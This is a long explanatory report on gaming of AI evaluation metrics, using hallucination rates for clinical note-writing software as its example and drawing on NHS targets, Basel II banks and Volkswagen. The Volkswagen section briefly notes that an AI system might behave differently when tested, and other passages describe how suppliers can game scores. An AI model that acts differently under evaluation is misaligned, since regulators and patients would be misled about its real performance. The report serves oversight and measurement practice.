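Evaluators can keep their test questions secret so that nobody can train models on them. Vectara keeps its articles secret, and *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, has a private set as well as a public one. A model that scores much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones has probably learned the public ones.

Test questions are harder to keep secret when a developer runs the model on its own computers. Singh and colleagues point out that such developers receive every question that Chatbot Arena's users put to their models. An evaluator who sends secret questions to a developer's servers also reveals them to the developer. A contract can forbid the developer to use the questions, but the evaluator may find it hard to check whether it complies.

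Replacing the questions regularly limits what a developer can gain from a leak, but makes it harder to compare scores over time. Artificial Analysis, for example, warns against comparing the two versions of AA-Omniscience. Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing the same models on both the old and new questions, which shows how much harder the new set is.

In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme of blind tests called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations can contribute unpublished data and a task, and developers can submit models for testing. Developers cannot access the data, according to PYMNTS, so the programme avoids the problem of sending questions to a company's servers. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

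The programme is still small. It started with three tests and results from one model. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually but has set no dates for the later phases. NIST's *FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, with language tasks to follow. A health authority therefore cannot yet use the programme to choose note-writing software. Participation is also voluntary, so a supplier that expects a poor result can stay away.

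NIST warns that a model's results may not carry over to new data or tasks, and that a published result is not an endorsement. If the programme later accepts recordings of medical consultations, a good score on them would still be weak evidence of how well the model would perform in a clinic whose patients speak differently from those recorded.

Blind data also don't prevent the other ways of raising a score. A system can decline difficult cases without having seen them, and a developer can submit many variants and advertise the best. NIST's road map does not mention a limit on submissions. A health authority that ran its own blind test could allow each supplier one scored attempt, count declined cases, and use new recordings for any retest.

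## What happens when institutions rely on metrics

When a health authority approves only software with a hallucination rate below 2%, suppliers have a reason to report a lower rate, and officials have a reason to stop asking questions once they see a rate under the limit. Researchers have studied both reactions in fields that relied on numbers long before anyone measured AI hallucination rates.

### Theories of numbers and control

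Under Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). The law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who studied why British governments failed to control inflation with money supply targets. People change their conduct when they know their data will be used to control them. A hallucination rate may be a fair guide to the quality of clinical notes when only engineers look at it but become a poor guide once approval depends on it.

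According to Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the 1970s, the pressure also damages the work. If officials judge schools by test scores, teachers may drill pupils for the test and neglect everything else. Similarly, a supplier might make its software leave out any symptom that was unclear in the audio. This would lower the hallucination rate but give doctors worse notes.

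In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials rely on numbers most when outsiders distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed strict cost-benefit rules while rival agencies and businesses were challenging its projects. A health authority that expects complaints from rejected suppliers is in a similar position. It can defend a rejection more easily by saying "your rate was 2.3% and the limit is 2%" than by saying "our doctors didn't trust the notes".

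Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can become a ritual. Auditors often inspect an organisation's system for checking its work instead of the work itself. An auditor could confirm that a supplier has a written test plan, signed records and a reported rate of 1.4% without reading any of the notes.

In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), the historian Jerry Muller describes metric fixation as the belief that standardised numbers can replace judgement based on experience, that publishing these numbers makes institutions accountable, and that tying rewards and penalties to them is the best way to motivate people. Muller does not object to measurement itself. A hospital may be fixated on metrics if it pays bonuses for a low error count, but not if it only counts errors to learn from them.

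The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for the practice of reporting exact predictions or estimates that the evidence cannot support. This fault can occur even if nobody reacts to the number. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) describes how the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives Congress a single figure for the budget impact of a new law. In 2010, the CBO and another office predicted that two health care bills would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no margin of error. When Manski presented research on ranges in 1988, another economist objected that clients need a single figure.

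Manski also describes researchers who cannot estimate what matters, so they give an exact answer to a different question. A supplier does the same if it does not know how often its notes mislead doctors and instead reports the percentage of unsupported sentences to one decimal place.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001, England's Department of Health began publishing ratings of zero to three stars for National Health Service organisations. The ratings summarised performance against about 50 targets, and a few of these, including waiting times, counted most. Managers of badly rated organisations could lose their jobs.

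The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the second quarter of 2004. In 2004/05, the official share who spent less than four hours there was 96%, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported this.

The organisations supplied much of the data behind their own ratings, and nobody audited it systematically. Bevan and Hood therefore could not estimate how common gaming was overall, but they found many examples in inspections, surveys and parliamentary reports:

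- A third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the eight-minute target.
- The target covered only life-threatening emergencies, and ambulance services put anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls in that category.
- Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

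An official who learns only that an organisation has met its target cannot tell how it did so. The same is true of a reported hallucination rate below 2%. The notes may be good, or the software may hallucinate less but leave more out. The supplier may also have padded the notes with safe claims or misreported the results.

But the targets also did what the government wanted. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the English regime. It subtracted the change in Scottish waiting times from the change in English ones. The difference estimates the policy's effect if waits in the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend.

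By this measure, the policy cut the average wait for planned hospital treatment by 13 days. The longest waits fell most. The 90th percentile, the wait that only one patient in ten exceeds, fell by 55 days. Hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment.

Propper and colleagues looked for harm and found little. Death rates within 30 days of admission did not rise relative to Scotland, and some fell. When the share of a hospital's patients about to exceed the target rose by one percentage point, suspensions from its waiting list rose by about 2% and removals by almost 3%. The researchers think this was probably harmless, but their measures of quality cover only patients whom hospitals treated. Those measures would also miss the eye patients, who lost their sight but did not die.

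Other research suggests that the targets helped. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, a study of the four-hour target whose abstract appears in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018), estimates that the target cut waits by 19 minutes and mortality by 14% among affected patients. The target also distorted some medical decisions, and doctors admitted more patients for costly hospital care. Gwyn Bevan, who had helped document the gaming, argued in the *BMJ* debate *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that targets had brought real improvements.

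Scotland, which had no strong sanctions, also published misleading figures. Its statistics left out patients who had deferred treatment or whom doctors considered a low priority, among others, a total of about 30,000 of the 109,000 people waiting in December 2002. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) reports that Scotland appeared to have met its 12-month target but would have missed it under English counting rules. An institution can therefore publish a flattering number by choosing what to count, even if nobody's job depends on the result.

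English waits probably did fall, though by less than the official figures suggest. Some of the best evidence comes from hospital discharge records, which the government did not use to check whether hospitals met the targets. There is rarely a second source like this for an AI supplier's hallucination rate, and a wait is much easier to define than a hallucination. Hospitals also had extra money and several years' notice of stricter targets, which made it easier for them to shorten waits honestly.

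### Banks that estimated their own risks

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so they can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

Supervisors had to approve each model. The bank first had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and later had to validate it annually.

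In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared different banks' estimates of the same company's chance of default. Supervisors approved the banks' models in stages, so for a time a company could have one loan from a bank whose capital depended on the estimate and another from a bank whose capital did not. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital.

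The gap between estimated and actual default rates was largest for the loans that looked safest. Banks estimated an average default rate of 0.06% for this group, but the actual rate was 0.53%. The banks needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in the group, but would have needed €6.10 if the rules had used actual defaults. Across all the loans under the new rules, the difference came to about €34.7 billion, or 76% of the capital required for their unsecured part.

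Several findings suggest that incentives caused the low estimates. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same company. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, so they seem to have known these loans were risky.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. The bias came mainly from new loans, perhaps because staff left unfavourable impressions of borrowers out of the models. Estimates for existing borrowers did not suddenly drop when the rules changed. Approving a model did not protect supervisors from bias in the information banks fed into it, the kind of gap one would expect from Power's account of auditing.

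An AI supplier that chooses its own judge, instructions and test cases has similar freedom. The bank rules, however, had no single pass mark, so every reduction in estimated risk could lower the capital a bank had to hold. A supplier whose rate is already well below 2% gains less from lowering it further, except in advertising.

More importantly, borrowers eventually default or repay, which shows whether a bank's estimates were right on average, whereas no comparable event reveals most errors in clinical notes. An authority could still adapt the researchers' method by comparing the rate a supplier submits with the rate the supplier's engineers use internally. If the engineers work with 3% and the supplier submits 1.4% for the same software, the authority should ask the supplier to explain the difference.

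### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

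Even perfectly accurate test results could give a false picture of emissions on the road, so better laboratory instruments or more test runs would not have revealed the problem. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators discovered Volkswagen's software after a 2014 study by West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation found high emissions from cars in use. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The EPA added screening for such software to its checks.

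Unlike most gaming in English hospitals, this was a deliberate technical deception. An AI system might behave differently in tests even if nobody programmed it to, so its test results could mislead without any intent to cheat. Emissions are also easier to measure than hallucinations, because instruments can detect nitrogen oxides without anyone having to interpret a sentence.

The table compares the three cases with the invented supplier of note-writing software.

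| | English health care | German banks | Volkswagen | AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the number | The organisations' own records | The banks' own models | Official emissions test | The supplier's own test |
| Fixed limit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, 2% |
| Test or rules known in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Evidence for checking the number | Patient surveys, inspections, discharge records | Actual defaults | Emissions on the road | Human checks of notes in use, if anyone makes them |

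### How people read precise numbers

A supplier may write "1.4%" instead of "about 1%" because it looks more scientific, and there is some evidence that this works. According to research summarised in *Numerical Feedback Roundness Affects the Choice of the Self vs. Others*, people often consider precise numbers credible and accurate, and negotiators who make precise offers seem better informed. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* cites evidence that people are more likely to follow advisers who give precise figures, but also evidence that they prefer round numbers because these are easier to process.

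Precision can slightly reduce the credibility of health risk estimates. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) showed 3,422 US adults an invented risk of kidney cancer with up to three decimal places, such as 2%, 2.1%, 2.13% or 2.133%. Participants found whole numbers the most believable and remembered them best. The effect on believability was tiny, and when participants compared two versions directly, large majorities considered them equally believable.

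These results don't show that an extra decimal reliably impresses readers, but under a fixed limit it can do harm even when it doesn't. An official who has to apply a 2% limit will approve software that scores 1.9% and reject software that scores 2.1%, whether or not they trust the decimal.

Suppliers may also fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, including one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

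| What participants read | Average trust in the number | Average trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on either kind of trust, while the verbal warning reduced both. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a later study of 10,519 people, found that a range around COVID-19 figures may slightly reduce trust in the number, but not in its source. A supplier that reports "1.4%, with a range of 0.9% to 2.1%" would therefore probably lose little trust among readers, but it may have trouble with the 2% limit because the top of its range exceeds it.

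A range alone may not be enough to inform readers. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, with no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. An official might react similarly to margins of 0.3 points and 1 point, unless someone points out that the wider range includes the limit.

The participants in these experiments were members of the public whose answers had no consequences. Procurement staff and auditors who read AI scores might notice a wide margin of error more readily, or be more inclined to ignore it because they need a figure to justify their decision. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* cites research showing that people often take a speaker's confidence as a sign of expertise, but that confidence backfires when listeners can check the speaker's accuracy. Buyers of note-writing software can seldom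 check its accuracy before they buy it.

### The case for numbers

A published limit on error rates makes arbitrary decisions harder. If officials approved a favoured supplier with a 4% error rate and rejected a competitor with 1%, someone would probably notice. A rejected supplier can also ask to see the errors counted against it and dispute each one. It would have little to dispute if officials said only that the reviewers disliked its system.

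Outsiders can also test a specific claim. The FTC could compare Workado's advertised accuracy of 98.3% with the students' results, but a vague claim such as "highly accurate" would have been harder to refute. Numbers even helped expose gaming in England, where some ambulance services recorded suspiciously many response times of eight minutes.

Bevan and Hood do not conclude that governments should abandon targets. They point out that the alternatives, such as direct orders from the centre or conflicting goals that nobody fully states, have well-known problems too. Managers given such conflicting goals can fail whatever they do.

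Numbers can also be more accurate than unaided expert judgement. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who co-developed construct validity, argued in 1954 that simple statistical rules often predict people's behaviour at least as well as clinicians do. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a review of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. On average, statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts, who did substantially better in only a small minority of the studies.

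This research strongly supports using numbers that have been checked against outcomes, as those in the reviewed studies were, but it gives less support to a hallucination rate whose relation to harm nobody has tested. An authority that cites the research in favour of a score should be able to show that the score predicts errors in signed notes better than a doctor's opinion does.

A single figure also saves effort and lets many people act on the same information. Manski accepts these arguments only in limited contexts, because a wrong figure may make a decision easier but worse. He finds little support for the claim that people in general cannot cope with uncertainty.

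### When a flawed score is better than none

Whether a flawed score is worth using depends on what the authority would use instead. It might rely on the supplier's demonstration, another clinic's opinion, or a doctor's reading of some of the notes, all of which can also mislead.

Suppose a doctor reads 30 notes. If the software makes errors in 5% of notes, the chance that the doctor sees no errors is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If it makes errors in 2% of notes, the chance is about 55%. The doctor would probably notice if the software were terrible or kept leaving out symptoms, but could not reliably tell these two products apart. A judge that scores thousands of notes might be able to, if its own errors are similar for both products.

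A score can help or harm the authority's decisions. In this example, half of the products on the market are good enough and half are not. The score passes 60% of the bad products, while a more thorough review by doctors passes 30% of them. The score's errors are independent of the doctors' errors.

| Evidence the authority uses | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Share of approved products that are good |
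|---|---|---|---|
| None, so it approves everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Score only | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Doctors' review only | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Both, and a product must pass each | 81% | 18% | 82% |

The flawed score is better than no evidence, and it adds some information to the doctors' review, though using both means rejecting more good products. But if the authority saves money by replacing the review with the score, the share of bad products among those it approves rises from 25% to 40%. If suppliers then learn to game the score until bad products pass as often as good ones, the score becomes useless.

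A score can also be useful as a reason to investigate. Bevan and Hood cite a description of most performance indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", because they prompt an investigation but do not provide the answer. An authority could use hallucination rates to choose which products doctors should examine first, or could investigate when a rate doubles after an update. If a rate is wrongly high, the doctors read some notes unnecessarily. To guard against rates that are wrongly low, they would also have to examine some products that appear safe.

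## What documentation would make a score usable

Before an authority can use a supplier's hallucination rate, it needs to know how the supplier produced the rate and which uses the rate covers. Suppose a supplier advertises version 3.1 of its note-writing software with the words "hallucination rate 3.3%". The figure comes from an automated judge, which flagged 264 of 8,000 drafts. The table uses invented entries to show the record that should accompany the figure.

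| Item | Entry for version 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Claim and context of use | Few drafts contain unsupported statements. Covers adult consultations in English without an interpreter, where a doctor corrects and signs every draft. The authority will use the rate to decide on approval. |
| Definition and borderline examples | Any statement that the recording does not support, even if it is true. "Advised to stop smoking" counts if nobody gave that advice. On a Tuesday, "three days of pain" does not count if the patient said "since the weekend". Omissions do not count. |
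| Unit, denominator and abstentions | Drafts with at least one hallucination ÷ all drafts. Leaves out 180 consultations for which the software produced no draft. |
| Origin and exposure of test items | Random consultations from 40 clinics, April to June 2026. The supplier used none of them for training or tuning. |
| Judge version, prompt and threshold | A language model, version of 3 March 2026, with its full prompt attached. It flags a draft if any sentence scores above 0.5. |
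| Human-labelled sample and judge error rates | Two clinicians checked 600 other random drafts and found hallucinations in 48, including 12 with a major error. The judge flagged 18 of the 48 (sensitivity 37.5%) and 2 of the other 552 (specificity 99.6%). |
| Corrected estimate | 8.0%, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points |
| Worst subgroup | With an interpreter: 27 of 150 drafts (18%). Within the claimed use, patients with strong accents: 17 of 150 (11%). |
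| Variants and runs tried | Six sets of instructions and two judges, on 1,200 separate consultations. One run of the final test. |
| Result that counts as failure | Fixed before the test: hallucinations in more than 60 of the 600 drafts, or in more than 15% of drafts for any group named in advance. |
| Events that void the score | A new version of the software or its underlying model, or use in another language or specialty. Otherwise the score expires in June 2027. |
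| Evidence from use | In a pilot at five clinics, independent doctors compared 300 signed notes with the recordings. Twelve notes (4%) still contained a hallucination. |

### The claim and the definition

The context of use is the task, users, inputs and decision for which the supplier offers the score as evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this idea to clinical outcome measures, such as questionnaires on which patients in a drug trial rate their pain. It qualifies a measure only for a stated context of use, because a questionnaire that suits adults with arthritis may not suit young children.

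For an AI system, the context includes how people use the output. Researchers at Princeton University point out that a system with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. If a hospital let version 3.1 file its notes without a doctor reading them, the authority would need a much lower error rate.

In its 2009 guidance on patient-reported outcome measures, the FDA also asks developers to show that a questionnaire covers what matters to patients, usually by interviewing them. Good results on other tests don't make up for a gap in coverage. A supplier could similarly ask doctors which errors they want the score to count. They would probably object that the definition for version 3.1 doesn't count omissions, and the authority could then ask for a separate omission rate.

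Borderline examples help a second team apply the definition the same way. Without them, one clinician might accept "three days of pain" as a reasonable inference while another flags it.

The authority can use the number of missing drafts to recalculate the rate. Counting the 180 consultations without a draft as failures would raise the judge's figure from 3.3% to 5.4%.

### The test items and the judge

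An authority needs to know where the test items came from and who has seen them, because a supplier that has seen the items can tune its software to them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep the items they use for tuning separate from those they use for the final result. As a rule of thumb, it suggests 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

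A supplier can publish the source, dates and selection method of its test items while showing the items themselves only to the authority. Publishing the items could spoil the test and, if they are medical consultations, would breach patients' privacy. Blind tests restrict access further, because the supplier never sees the items.

The judge's version and prompt matter because changing either can alter the rate. The network adds that two companies may offer the same model with materially different capabilities, so evaluators should record the provider as well. It also advises them to keep the judge's logs, which would let the authority see why the judge passed a particular draft.

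Suppliers may consider the judge's prompt a trade secret. They could show it to the authority in confidence and publish only the judge's error rates, which reveal little about how the judge works. But nobody can interpret a hallucination rate without knowing how the supplier defines a hallucination, so an auditor's approval is a poor substitute for publishing the definition, although Pieces Technologies' settlement allows that substitution.

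The most expensive item is the human-labelled sample. For version 3.1, two clinicians each checked 1,050 drafts, including 150 for each of three patient groups. At ten minutes per draft, that comes to 350 hours, which a small company might not be able to afford.

A small company could check fewer drafts and report a wider range. If its clinicians checked 150 drafts and found hallucinations in 12, the estimate would still be 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%. This would take 50 hours, and the company would not need a judge. Hospitals or regulators could also pay for a shared test set so each supplier did not have to recruit its own clinicians.

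The network acknowledges that evaluators with few resources have to set priorities, but does not specify which practices should come first. For a hallucination rate, human labels are a good place to start, because the judge's figure means little without them.

The supplier should also list the variants it tried, so that the authority can tell whether the advertised rate is the best of several.

### Turning "3.3%" into a supported statement

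Laboratories follow a standard procedure for stating how uncertain a measurement is, set out in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2008). A laboratory first corrects for known systematic errors. It then estimates each remaining source of uncertainty as a standard uncertainty, which is comparable to a standard deviation, and combines these estimates.

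The judge is known to miss most hallucinations. It flagged only 18 of the 48 drafts in which the clinicians found one. PPI++, which combines the clinicians' labels with the judge's verdicts, gives a corrected rate of 8.0% with a standard uncertainty of 0.93 percentage points.

The definition adds more uncertainty. The clinicians disagreed about 18 borderline drafts, and a senior colleague counted nine of them as hallucinations. Counting none of the 18 would have given 39 drafts out of 600, or 6.5%, and counting all 18 would have given 57, or 9.5%. The rate could be 1.5 points higher or lower. If every value in that range is equally plausible, dividing 1.5 by √3, as the guide does, gives a standard uncertainty of 0.87 points.

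If the two sources of uncertainty are independent, their squares add:

combined standard uncertainty = √(0.93² + 0.87²) ≈ 1.27 points

Doubling this gives a margin of about 2.5 points, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence. The guide says two significant digits are usually enough for an uncertainty, so the supplier should report 8.0% ± 2.5 points. Even this margin may be too narrow, because the drafts came from only 40 clinics. If error rates vary between clinics, the supplier has to add that variation too.

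The advertised 3.3% lies well below this range. The supplier could replace it with a statement such as:

> We tested version 3.1 on consultations in English at 40 clinics between April and June 2026. About 8% of its drafts (probably 5% to 11%) contained a statement that the recording did not support. About 2% (1% to 4%) contained one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. We did not measure omissions. We advise against using the software in consultations with an interpreter, because 18% of drafts from those consultations contained an unsupported statement.

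Without the human labels, the supplier could truthfully say only that an automated judge flagged 264 of 8,000 drafts and that nobody had checked how many hallucinations it missed. This would be of little use to a buyer.

### Weak results, failure and expiry

An average can hide a group of patients for whom the software works badly. Before the test, the supplier named three groups to check separately: patients over 75, patients with strong accents and patients who needed an interpreter. It checked extra drafts from these groups because a random sample of 600 might include very few of them. The extra drafts do not count towards the overall rate, since they would give the groups too much weight.

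The worst result among many groups will look bad partly by chance. If ten groups all had a true rate of 8% and clinicians checked 150 drafts from each, the highest measured rate would average about 11%. Version 3.1's 11% rate for patients with strong accents might therefore be partly chance, even with only three groups. Chance is a poor explanation for the 18% rate with an interpreter, which has a 95% interval of 13% to 25%.

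The supplier had also planned to offer the software for consultations with an interpreter. It had to drop that use because it had promised to treat a rate above 15% in any named group as a failure. Without that promise, the supplier could have seen the result and then called 18% acceptable for difficult conversations. The network considers it best practice for evaluators to agree on their approach and objectives before they collect data, which researchers call preregistration.

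The overall result passed because 48 is below the limit of 60 drafts, or 10% of 600. But the top of the corrected range is 10.5%, so an authority that required the whole range to lie below 10% would have rejected the software.

The documentation should also say when a score expires, because software changes. The FDA may ask for new evidence when a developer changes a questionnaire in a way that could affect the answers, such as by translating it. Replacing the language model in version 3.1 would void its score, but replacing the judge would not, because the corrected estimate is for drafts that clinicians have already checked.

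About 4% of signed notes in the pilot still contained a hallucination, with a 95% interval of 2% to 7%. This rate is closer to a measure of harm than the rate for drafts. If the clinics in the pilot resembled the others, doctors had removed only about half of the errors, and an authority that had assumed they would catch nearly all of them would have reason to reconsider.

Methods for collecting such evidence are still developing. In a March report on monitoring AI systems after release, NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review, and found repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

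### What existing guidance leaves out

Existing guidance covers many of these items, but mostly from the testers' point of view. NIST's AI 800-2 is a set of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. NIST released an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December.

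The draft covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. It asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government. It also encourages them to consider reporting results for individual test items.

The researchers at Princeton University praised the structure but recommended that evaluators report how failures vary, including the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity, as well as averages. A supplier that reported an average rate with a confidence interval might still not reveal that, as in version 3.1, a quarter of the affected drafts contained a major error.

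The draft is written mainly for technical staff. The Box Commons, a little-known group, argues in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that NIST should also consider non-technical people who rely on the results, for example to check compliance or set insurance terms. The draft also covers only automated benchmark tests, so an authority would need other guidance on evidence from use. In August 2026, NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on designing assessments around an organisation's own objectives. It could help an authority decide what to test, but not what evidence to demand from a supplier.

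The July 2026 paper from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft and comes closer to the record for version 3.1. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, state what they leave out, validate the judge against human labels and record the settings they tried and discarded. It also suggests prediction-powered inference to make judges' results more reliable.

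But the paper does not cover how to interpret results, and it sets no minimum accuracy for a judge. An evaluator could validate the judge as recommended, find a sensitivity of 37.5% and still report 3.3% as the headline figure. The paper also doesn't ask evaluators to report results by patient group, state what result would count as failure or set an expiry date.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show compliance with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers only the most capable models and severe risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, so it would not apply to a supplier of note-writing software. As the network notes, an appendix to that chapter requires model evaluations to have three properties:

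- Internal validity means that the result is correct for the test itself and does not come from a flaw in the method. The advertised 3.3% lacks it, because the judge missed most of the hallucinations.
- External validity means that the result holds outside the test. A test at 40 clinics is better evidence of this than a test on recordings by actors.
- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A supplier that doesn't record its judge's version makes this impossible.

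The three terms omit construct validity. A supplier could count unsupported statements correctly, get the same rate in other clinics and let others reproduce it, and the rate would still not show whether the notes were complete. The terms are also goals, so an overseer would have to decide which documents prove that a supplier has met them.

### Labels that nobody reads

The United States is abandoning a more specific requirement for health software. Since January 2025, companies with federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool the software offers, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data behind it and how well it performs. The California Attorney General's Office (2026)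 compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, removed the requirement in its HTI-5 rule, completed in October. The requirement still applies until the change takes effect on 28 December 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that HTI-5 also ends the duty to review and update the attributes and the practices for managing a tool's risks.

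ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. When ONC first proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The government expects savings of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others.

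Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the labels. Some argued that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not bedside clinicians. That is a good answer to the objection that clinicians ignored the labels, although it does not show how often those staff used them. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals should now write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital could probably insist on this, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

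The source attributes would not have been enough to interpret a hallucination rate. They required a developer to report how well a tool performed, but not the errors of an automated judge. The requirement covered predictive tools, so it may not have applied to software that only drafts notes.

Different readers need different amounts of detail. A doctor who uses version 3.1 needs little more than the supplier's revised statement. The authority needs the full record, and a few specialists also need the prompts and labelled drafts behind it. If the supplier gave everything to everyone, it would be more likely that nobody read the important parts.

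### What paper cannot do

A company can also avoid publishing a record by deciding that the rule does not apply to it. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to post the results. Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators look for the audits of 391 employers. The students found audits for 18 and the required notices to job applicants for 13.

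The study does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and employers have wide discretion over whether their tool falls under the law, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignored its duty. Nearly all the published audits showed selection rates that passed a common rule of thumb for discrimination, possibly because employers with worse results did not publish them.

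A health authority can avoid part of this problem by approving only software with a complete record. It would then not need to search for missing records, but it could still receive false ones. A supplier could invent the clinicians' labels or leave out the drafts that made its software look worst.

To check for this, the authority can re-judge a sample. Suppose the clinicians had passed 5% of the 552 apparently clean drafts by mistake. The true rate in the sample would then be nearly 13% instead of 8%. If the authority's own doctors checked 60 of the clean drafts, chosen at random, the chance that they would find at least one mistake is:

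1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

This would take one doctor ten hours at ten minutes per draft. The authority has to choose the drafts itself, after the supplier has submitted its labels. Otherwise, the supplier could prepare those drafts more carefully than the rest. One disputed label would be a reason to check more, but it would not prove dishonesty, since clinicians disagree about borderline cases.

Re-checking has already revealed problems in another government programme. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. These figures do not show how many requests the AI approved wrongly.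 To find out, an authority would need to re-check a random sample of approvals.

The public learned about the programme's problems only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The records showed that Medicare's administrators had sent compliance demands to four of the six AI companies in the first three months without announcing it. Because the government did not publish its checks, buyers elsewhere could not learn from them.

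Independent testing removes the supplier's control over the test items, the judge and which result is reported. It costs more than re-judging a sample, and a laboratory that depends on suppliers for its income may hesitate to fail them. The authority could reduce that pressure by choosing the laboratory itself and charging all suppliers the same fee.

Incident reports can reveal errors that no test covered. The researchers at Princeton University recommend learning from aviation, where pilots and others report problems through a confidential national system. A similar system for clinical notes might show that several clinics had found the same invented drug allergy after an update. The authority could then suspend the software's approval while it investigated.

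Such reports cannot replace the hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many errors go unreported. A clinic with many reports may have bad software or unusually careful doctors. The reports also leave out hallucinations that doctors miss, which may be the most dangerous ones, so the authority would still need people to compare some signed notes with the recordings.
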